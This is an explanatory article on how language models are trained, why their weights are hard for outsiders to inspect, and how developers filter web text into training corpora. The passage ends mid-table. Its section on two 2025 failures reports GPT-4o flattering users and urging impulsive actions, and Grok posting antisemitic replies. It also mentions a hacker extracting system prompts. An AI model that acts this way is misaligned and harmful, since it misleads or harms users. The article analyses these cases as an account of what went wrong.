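# How training data and weights shape what a language model learns, and why outsiders find the weights hard to inspect

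## What a language model is made of and how it is trained

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Programmers write the code that carries out the calculation, but not the facts, phrasings and habits that appear in the output. Those depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), a very large collection of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the function is good at predicting a large body of text, called the corpus. Someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does could study the corpus and the weights, but developers seldom publish the corpus, and the weights are billions of numbers without labels.

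The whole procedure fits in the 200 lines of code of *microgpt*, a February 2026 program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a tiny language model, with 4,192 weights, on 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". Commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights, and their developers use far more text and much faster hardware, but Karpathy says the core algorithm is the same. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is among the best documented models of a useful size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of its training in *Olmo 3* and have released the corpus and the code along with the weights.

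### From text to probabilities

A computer cannot multiply words, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer that serves as an arbitrary label. In microgpt, the tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. Large models use roughly 100,000 tokens. A common word such as "the" is a single token, while a rare word takes several.

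Suppose a model has received the first two words of "dogs chase cats", one token each, and must produce probabilities for the third. It first looks up each token in a table of weights that holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector has 16 numbers in microgpt, 4,096 in the smaller Olmo 3 and 5,120 in the larger. Microgpt adds a second vector for the token's position, so that the calculation can account for word order. Newer models handle position in other ways.

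The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Microgpt has one layer; the two Olmo 3 models have 32 and 64. Each layer has two parts, and the first, attention, is the only place in the model where information moves from one token's position to another's. The layer multiplies each vector by three grids of weights (matrices) to get three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at "chase" with the key at "dogs" by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The larger the result, the more of the value at "dogs" goes into the vector at "chase". In a trained model, this might add the information that an animal is doing the chasing. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. To save computation, three out of every four layers in Olmo 3 also limit each position to the nearest 4,096 tokens.

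The second part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer (four times longer in microgpt), sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix that returns it to its original length. Each entry in the longer vector is called a neuron. Its value is a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, or zero if that sum is negative. Microgpt has 64 neurons. Olmo 3 uses a more elaborate function in place of zeroing, but the arrangement is the same. Both parts of the layer add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it, so the vector at "chase" accumulates the results of each layer it passes through.

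All these intermediate numbers, including the neurons' values, are called activations. The weights stay the same whatever the user types, but the model computes new activations for each input and can discard them afterwards.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "chase" into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the calculation again.

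In microgpt, the lookup tables and output matrix contain 1,120 weights, attention contains 1,024 and the MLP contains 2,048. Matrices in full-scale models are much larger. A single square matrix 5,120 numbers on a side, the width of the larger Olmo 3's vectors, contains 26 million weights.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For language models this is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

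L = −log p(true next token)

The loss is 0 if the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. A model that guesses evenly among microgpt's 27 tokens has a loss of log 27, or about 3.3, which is roughly where Karpathy's program starts. After 1,000 training steps the loss falls to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing evenly among eleven tokens. Nobody has to label the corpus, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next.

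The second ingredient is a rule for changing the weights. For each weight w, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss through every multiplication and addition, and computes the gradient ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Then every weight takes a small step in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Each weight moves a little in the direction that would lower the loss.

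A small example shows how both formulas work. The vocabulary has only three words, "dogs", "chase" and "cats", and each vector has two numbers. After "dogs chase", the last layer outputs the vector (1, 2). The output matrix has the row (0, 1) for "dogs", (2, −1) for "chase" and (1, 0) for "cats". Multiplying each row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding the products gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Softmax exponentiates these scores to get 7.39, 1 and 2.72, then divides each by their total, 11.11. The model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.665 and "cats", the true next word, only 0.245. The loss is −log 0.245, or 1.41.

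With softmax, the gradient for each score turns out to be very simple. It is the probability the word got, minus 1 if the word was the right one. For "cats" that makes 0.245 − 1 = −0.755. To get from the score to the two weights in the "cats" row, multiply by the two entries of the vector, which gives −0.755 and −1.51. With a learning rate of 0.1, the row moves from (1, 0) to about (1.08, 0.15). The same arithmetic on the other two rows produces this:

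| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Gradient for the score | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2.00 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.67 | 0.518 |
| chase | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.05 | 0.094 |
| cats | 1.00 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.38 | 0.388 |

One step cut the loss from 1.41 to 0.95, although "dogs" still has the highest probability. The step changed six weights here, but in a real model it would also adjust the weights in every earlier layer, which would change the vector (1, 2).

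Real training takes smaller steps and bases each one on far more text. The learning rate for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 peaked at 0.0003, and each step averaged over about 4 million tokens, with about 1.4 million steps in the first stage of training. Practical programs, including microgpt, also refine the rule with a method called Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and uses them to scale that weight's step. The rule contains nothing specific to grammar or facts, which the model learns through training to predict the next token.

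### The stages of training

Developers repeat this procedure in several stages, with different text in each. The first stage, pretraining, is by far the longest. For Olmo 3, it covered nearly 6 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from academic papers and computer code, which the team had filtered and mixed beforehand. Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from about six times as many tokens.

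Midtraining follows, using the same loss on a much smaller and more selective corpus. Olmo 3's midtraining corpus contained 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, with some worked reasoning and examples of instructions to prepare the model for later training. The team ran this stage twice on the larger model, with the text in a different order each time, and averaged the two resulting sets of weights. Further training on long documents then raised the amount of text the model could take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights to study the effects of text about AI. They trained on long documents during midtraining instead of afterwards, and they point to a debate over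 whether midtraining is a distinct stage.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of training on example conversations instead of documents. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, other models generated most of the example answers.

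The next step is preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and the worse ones from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of that size. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of imitating text. A program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics the scorer compares the result with a known solution, and for code it runs tests.

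| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion weights | Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion weights | Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens, run twice | 50 billion tokens |
| Long documents | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | within midtraining |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45 billion tokens | 45 billion tokens | about 4 billion tokens |
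| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | 200,000 pairs | 270,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 105,000 prompts | none |

The last row understates the amount of text. Answers during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so even one answer per prompt would total over a billion tokens. Pretraining is still the largest stage by any count. Training the larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, and 47 of those days were spent on the base model.

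These proportions don't directly measure influence on the model. After the first release, the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, using the same set of prompts. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

### Code, data, weights and product

An outsider who asks to "see the model" might mean the code, the training data or the weights. The code includes both the program that trains the model and the shorter one that runs it. The training data includes the data from all the stages above. The weights are a file, or several files if the developer has kept checkpoints, which are copies saved at different moments of training.

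The fourth is the deployed product, which includes more than the weights. A company that offers a chatbot usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. The model processes the instructions, the question and the reply as one sequence of tokens. The company also chooses how much randomness to allow when drawing tokens, may run a compressed copy of the weights to save memory, and may add filters or a search tool. Two products with identical weights can behave differently because of these choices, and a company can change any of them overnight without retraining the model.

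An open-weight release includes the weights and the code needed to run the model. It generally leaves out the training data and often the training code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, puts Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in this class. It contrasts them with OLMo 2, which was released with its data, code, training logs and thousands of checkpoints. Some open-weight releases include even less. For Qwen 3 32B, Alibaba published the finished assistant but no base model, so outsiders cannot compare the weights before and after post-training.

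Companies use the phrase "open source" loosely, so the label does not establish what outsiders can inspect. IBM and Meta both apply it to their models, and Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* reports some debate over whether they should. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires the weights, the full training code and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold text they cannot legally share if they describe it, so a model can meet this definition even if outsiders cannot search everything it learned from.

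Missing training data can undermine research even when the weights are available. Most published work on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models, and Ettinger and colleagues object that nobody outside the developer can check whether the test questions were already in those models' training text. They cite experiments in which meaningless rewards improved a model about as much as correct ones did, which they link to test questions in the midtraining data. Researchers using Olmo 3 can search its training data for the test questions.

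## Why the weights, not the code, carry most of the behaviour

The code is the easiest part for an outsider to read, but it gives little idea of what a model will write. It is a general procedure for turning numbers into other numbers, and it can be identical in a model that writes names and one that writes poems. Most of the difference between such models is in their weights. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on instructions, documents and filters outside the weights. In July 2025, xAI blamed one notorious failure on instructions alone.

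### One program, many models

Microgpt makes the point easy to check, because the whole program is in one file. Anyone can take Karpathy's published code, skip the training and run the loop that generates names. The untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the 27 tokens, so it produces strings of random letters. If the probabilities were exactly equal, more than half of the strings would reach the program's 16-letter limit before an end marker came up.

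Training changes the weights but not the code, and afterwards the same loop produces plausible names such as "kamon". Karpathy says such a model can learn, for example, that names often start with a consonant, that "q" and "u" tend to go together, and that three consonants in a row are rare. Nobody wrote these patterns into the 200 lines of code.

Different text produces a different model. Karpathy suggests replacing the names in the training data with city names, Pokémon names or short poems, which requires no other changes to the program. Commenters on his code have adapted it to melodies and to stories told in emoji. The same holds for full-scale models. Olmo 3's base model and the assistant trained from it share an architecture, but only the assistant reliably answers questions. Researchers can also edit a model's weights to change a single fact it has learned, without changing the code.

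The code limits what a model can do by fixing the number of layers and how far back attention can reach. Microgpt, for example, cannot produce a 20-letter name, whatever its weights. But Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma write in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that even someone with complete access to the code for training and running a model could not fully predict the system's behaviour, which depends largely on the weights. They compare the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. If anything, this comparison understates the importance of the weights, because an unfurnished building still provides shelter, while a model with random weights is useless.

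### How large each part is

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up 2 bytes. The weights of a 7-billion-weight model therefore take up

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14,000,000,000 bytes, or 14 gigabytes.

Microgpt's source file contains the core algorithm in roughly 10 kilobytes, so the larger model's 14 gigabytes of weights are about 1.4 million times its size. This exaggerates the gap, because microgpt leaves out everything that makes a model fast or convenient. Karpathy's nanochat is a fairer comparison because it is a complete ChatGPT-style system with its own web page for users. The programmer Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts it at around 8,000 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is 320 kilobytes, so the weights are still more than 40,000 times as large.

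The code stays short because it repeats the same steps. The number of layers is a setting near the top of microgpt. Changing it from 1 to 32, the depth of the smaller Olmo 3, would raise the number of weights from 4,192 to 99,424 without adding a line of code.

The sheer number of weights makes them hard to inspect. A programmer could read microgpt in an afternoon, but reading 7 billion numbers at one per second, without sleep, would take about 222 years. Size doesn't prove that the weights determine behaviour, however, since an untrained model's weights take up just as much space.

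### Why code review works for ordinary software

Suppose an online shop rejects every order from Norway. A programmer can search the code for the error message, find the condition that triggers it, and see that someone left Norway off a list of countries. Adding Norway and placing a test order confirms the cause. The programmer can also tell from the list which other countries the shop will reject.

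Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss Norway. The code that runs the model contains no line about Norway or about refusing. The model produces the refusal through the same multiplications as every other answer, and each token depends on a large share of the model's weights. A programmer who stepped through the calculation would find every line working as intended. A chatbot that discusses Norway freely would run the same lines in the same order, but with different weights.

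This difference has become part of an American constitutional dispute over whether the government may restrict the publication of weights. The First Amendment protects speech, and since the 1990s several courts have treated source code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics, sued over export rules that stopped him from sharing an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts adopted the reasoning.

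Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that First Amendment protection does not generally extend to distributing weights, which people use mainly to instruct a machine and not to explain ideas to one another. Comparing a toy model's source code with its weights, he writes that anyone with basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert could get no meaning from the weights without running the model or analysing it with a computer. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that weights are almost never anyone's expression because no human writes them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

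Rozenshtein and the Lawfare writers both compare weights to machine code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Machine code usually comes from source code that a programmer wrote, so a reviewer who cannot read the machine code can ask for the source code. Weights have no equivalent source code. The closest thing is the training code together with the training text, and someone who read both would still have to work out what the model had learned.

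EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, rejects the legal conclusion. It argues that software conveys ideas and know-how as well as performing a function, and that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns as the old controls on encryption. In a February 2026 ruling on designs for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not shown its own code to be expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still considers it unclear whether weights are speech. However the courts rule, Rozenshtein is still right that nobody can read weights the way programmers read code.

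### What surrounds the weights in a product

Some of the software around the weights works by adding text to the model's input. The simplest example is the system prompt, which contains the company's instructions. Attention carries information from these instructions to every later position, which changes the activations and therefore the output. According to Nobel and colleagues, Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, while OpenAI and Google generally keep theirs secret. Retrieval software searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the input, which lets a model answer questions about events after its training. Memory features add notes from a user's earlier conversations.

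Tools let a chatbot act as well as write. The surrounding software checks the model's output for requests in a set format, such as to run a calculation or send an email, then carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. The weights determine which requests the model writes, but the company decides which ones its software will carry out. Filters can also block a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, so a user may see a refusal when the model produced a full answer.

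The sampling settings act at the very last step. Before applying softmax, the software divides each token's score by a number called the temperature. In the example of "dogs chase", the untrained scores were 2 for "dogs", 0 for "chase" and 1 for "cats". The same weights then give these probabilities:

| Temperature | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
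| 2 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |

At a temperature of 2, this model would write "cats" more than twice as often as at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it would write "dogs" every time.

Most of these additions still depend on the weights. An instruction to be polite works only because training has made the model follow instructions, and no system prompt would get a sensible answer from a model with random weights. Tools and filters are partial exceptions, because a calculator supplies correct sums that the model might get wrong, and a filter can block text from any model.

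### Two failures in 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the problem to post-training, where developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

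OpenAI had the code, the data and the weights, but it still released the update. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. On the Sunday after the release, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

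The system prompt may have contributed to the problem too. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback, and found differences that could explain the flattery. Some differences were to be expected, however, because OpenAI had just edited the prompt as an emergency measure. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both training and system prompts. But the company replaced the whole model after changing the prompt, which suggests that the new instructions had not been enough.

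Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July to the software that feeds the model had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

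To find the cause, xAI's engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions. They settled on three passages: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to match whatever was in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The company removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt.

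None of the three passages mentions Hitler or Jews. How Grok responded to them depended on the posts in its input and on what its weights already stored. xAI's statement is therefore credible if it means that the weights had not changed, but not if it means that they played no part. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that training probably contributed. Czopek also points to another change in the instructions, made over the 4 July weekend, when xAI told Grok in its published prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Nobel and colleagues link Grok's posts to that edit. Outsiders cannot settle which instructions mattered most without the model and the full text it received.

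The causes were different, and so were the repairs. xAI could identify the lines responsible and delete them, as a programmer would, although it had to run the model to find them. OpenAI had no such lines to delete, so it went back to an older set of weights and offered an "early assessment" of which training changes had combined badly.

### What an audit of the weights alone would miss

If xAI's account is right, an auditor who compared Grok's weights from before and after the update would have found them identical. Testing the model without the outdated instructions and the threads from X might not have produced anything alarming either. With GPT-4o, the auditor would have found that the weights had changed, and could have detected the flattery by testing both versions, if they had thought to look for it.

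To assess a product, an auditor also needs the system prompt, the sources that the retrieval software can search, the permissions attached to each tool, the filters and the sampling settings. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and because memory differs from user to user, no single test set-up would show the auditor what every user sees. All of these can change without a new set of weights, so an audit holds only for the configuration tested. To check whether the product has changed since then, the auditor needs dated records of each component and logs of what the system did in use. Nobel and colleagues note that openness standards for software rarely cover such logs, and that without them a system with fully public code and weights can remain opaque in everyday use.

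An open-weight model may run in thousands of configurations, because anyone who downloads the weights can write a new system prompt and leave out the original developer's filters. Only an audit of the weights applies to every copy, though it cannot show how a particular copy will behave once someone has built a product around it.

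## How developers choose the training text

Developers influence a model before training starts by choosing its training text, a process known as data curation. They begin with far more text than they want. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept about 9.7 billion after cleaning. Programs do nearly all of this work, but each program reflects somebody's judgement about which text is worth learning from.

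### From web pages to English text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that dates to 2007. Olmo 3 used 104 snapshots, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the AI company Hugging Face, used 96. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers instead. The Olmo team also ran its own crawler to collect academic PDFs. This crawler obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls, so the collection lacks work whose owners had opted out or charged for access.

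A saved web page mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and formatting code, and an extraction program has to separate the article from the rest. Common Crawl supplies extracted text, but Penedo and colleagues found too many menus in it and went back to the original pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), another open corpus project, compared two extraction programs with Common Crawl's version. Both led to better models than Common Crawl's text did, and the project chose the one that ran eight times faster than the other. Olmo 3 uses the same program.

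The next filter checks each document's language. A small classifier estimates the probability that a document is in English, and both FineWeb and Olmo 3 require at least 0.65. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), this check came early and discarded about half of all documents. Olmo 3 runs it late, when it removes only 2.4% of the original pool, presumably because most pages in other languages have already failed an earlier rule. Filtering for other languages removes much more. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes one crawl of 2.3 billion documents that was filtered for a German model. The language check left 19.2 million, and the remaining filters left 1.87 million, fewer than one in a thousand of the original documents.

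### Rules for discarding pages

Rule-based filters count things that a program can check quickly. Ettinger and colleagues break down what each one removed from Olmo 3's web pages:

| Filter | What it discards | Share of original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Pages whose address contains a blocked word, mostly spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
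| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Documents with little left after the removal of lines such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents that are probably not in English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Documents with fewer than five sentences, or with many suspicious ones | 3.7% |

Together these filters discarded about 85% of the pages, for roughly $11,300 in computing costs. The filters are crude, and the last one rejects even a good poem if it has only four sentences. C4, an older corpus, dropped every page that contained a curly bracket, which excluded a lot of computer code. It also dropped every line without closing punctuation, which removed many headings, list items and lines of verse. Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens,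 and they developed rules that gave better results while discarding less text.

### Finding near-copies

Crawlers revisit the same pages and websites republish each other's text, so the 38.7 billion documents that passed Olmo 3's rules included many copies. Training on repeated text wastes computing time and makes a model more likely to memorise that text. Exact copies are easy to find. A program computed a numerical fingerprint for each document and kept one document per fingerprint, which left 12.8 billion documents.

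Two copies that differ only in a date have different fingerprints. Comparing every document with every other would take about 80 billion billion comparisons, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. Take two short notices:

- The museum opens at nine on weekdays
- The museum opens at ten on weekdays

MinHash treats each notice as a set of overlapping runs of words. With runs of two words, each notice has six, and the two share four of them. Together they have eight different runs, so their similarity (shared runs divided by different runs) is 4/8, or 0.5.

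A hash function then gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for that run. For each hash function, the program keeps only the smallest number in each notice. Here are four invented hash functions:

| Run of words | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the museum | both | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| museum opens | both | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| opens at | both | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
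| on weekdays | both | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| at nine | first | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| nine on | first | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| at ten | second | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| ten on | second | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| **Smallest, first notice** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Smallest, second notice** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest numbers agree for two of the four functions, which gives the correct similarity of 0.5. With so few functions, getting exactly 0.5 is partly luck, but the chance of agreement for each function equals the similarity. This is because each of the eight runs is equally likely to get the lowest number, and the notices agree only if one of the four shared runs gets it. A short list of numbers can therefore replace a whole document when estimating similarity.

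FineWeb uses runs of five words and 112 hash functions, divided into 14 groups of eight. The program treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, and it can find such matches by looking up identical groups, without comparing every pair. For documents with similarity s, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. The two museum notices would not match at all, because every run of five words includes either "nine" or "ten". On a 500-word page, however, changing one word affects at most five of the 496 runs, so the similarity stays at about 0.98 and the program almost certainly finds the copy.

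Developers also have to decide which copy to keep. FineWeb keeps one at random, and Olmo 3 keeps the most recently crawled. To save computation, the Olmo team split its corpus into 32 parts and searched each one separately, so up to 32 near-copies of a page could survive. This step left 9.8 billion documents. A last pass removed long passages that recur across documents, such as standard headers, and cut the text by another 14%.

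Removing more duplicates can leave worse training text. Penedo and colleagues first searched for near-copies across all 96 web snapshots at once, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. What remained of a 2013 snapshot had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text than the part they had removed. A page that turns up in many crawls is often one that people wanted to keep online. They switched to searching each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

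### How a classifier learns what good text is

Rules can filter out junk, but they can't separate clear explanations from dull ones. To do that, developers train a quality classifier on two sets of documents, one of good examples and one of ordinary web text. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, so the choice of good examples determines what it treats as quality.

Olmo 3's examples of good text include instructions and answers written by AI models, posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and two collections of chatbot conversations. A web page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, which favour a different kind of writing.

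Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a document x:

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is how common documents like x are in the good pile, and p_web(x) is how common they are on the web. If tutorials make up 10% of both the good pile and the web, they score 0.5. If glossaries make up 1% of the good pile but only 0.1% of the web, they score 0.91 and rank above tutorials, although the good pile has ten times as many tutorials as glossaries. Text therefore scores higher for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for resembling the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering could leave a corpus less like the good pile than before, and concluded that the method works mainly by removing noise.

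The ordinary pile is also a problem because it contains many well-written pages, which the classifier learns to count as bad. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the piles used for DataComp-LM and found that it rated some nonsensical scripts as certain to be good.

A page's writing style can also affect whether it is selected. FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, relies on a small classifier trained to reproduce a larger model's ratings of pages for educational value. The larger model was Llama 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. Scores rose on all three classifiers they tested, and about 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Some of the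 error comes from the original ratings. Human raters scored the educational value of 100 documents 0.77 points lower than the Llama model did, on a scale of 0 to 5. The usual error is probably smaller, since the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

### What harm filters remove

Some developers also filter out text they consider harmful, with lists of offensive words or with classifiers trained to recognise abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples from an August 2024 crawl. They found about 128,000 mentions of named people in each sample and used Wikidata, a public database, to sort the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter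 removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
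| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five harm filters, the group that lost the largest share was a group of women, usually Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women less visible in training text. However, most of the losses are below 1%, and with Perspective the groups hardly differ. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, although it was not among the most common in the samples. A developer may intend to remove such text, but doing so also changes which women appear in the training text.

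The filters flag different text as harmful. The profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The C4 list mostly matched sexual words, while the most frequent matches on the HateBase list included "slave" and "married to", which must occur in many ordinary histories and biographies.

The two quality filters removed far more text than the harm filters and affected men more, but they were poor at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia version discarded 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of what remained. The study covers only people with Wikidata entries, who are disproportionately Western and male, and leaves out mentions of groups such as "immigrants".

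### Removing test questions

Filtering with quality classifiers can also increase the share of text that developers would rather leave out, such as test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a set of French and English models, mixed 35 documents of test questions into almost 100,000 web pages and ranked them all with four classifiers. The DataComp-LM classifier ranked the test questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of a corpus would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the remaining text. The examples of good text used to train this classifier are largely questions and answers, which resemble test questions.

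The Olmo team wrote a program to remove documents that contain test questions. It takes short runs of words at intervals from each document and looks them up in a list of test questions. When it finds a match, it checks the words on either side and discards the document if enough of them also match. The program found complete test sets in some widely used public datasets. An early version missed the questions from one major test because of a processing error.

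The team applied this program only to midtraining and long-document text, citing research that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Leaked questions may therefore remain in the pretraining corpus. The team had ranked the text in that corpus with a classifier whose examples of good text included the same sources as DataComp-LM's.

### Mixing the sources

After cleaning, the team had a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and planned to train on 5.93 trillion. Developers can raise a source's share of the mix, but if the source is small, the model has to read it several times. In the toolkit for *Dolma* (2024), the predecessor of Olmo 3's corpus, this simply means listing the same files more than once. The average number of passes is

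passes = share of mix × tokens in mix / tokens in source

Olmo 3's mathematical web pages come to 34.1 billion tokens, or 0.37% of the pool. At that share, the model would have read about two thirds of them once. The team raised the share to 2.56%, which gives 0.0256 × 5,930 / 34.1, or about 4.5 passes. Raising it to 10% would have required more than 17. The same calculation for each source gives:

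| Source | Share of pool | Share of mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
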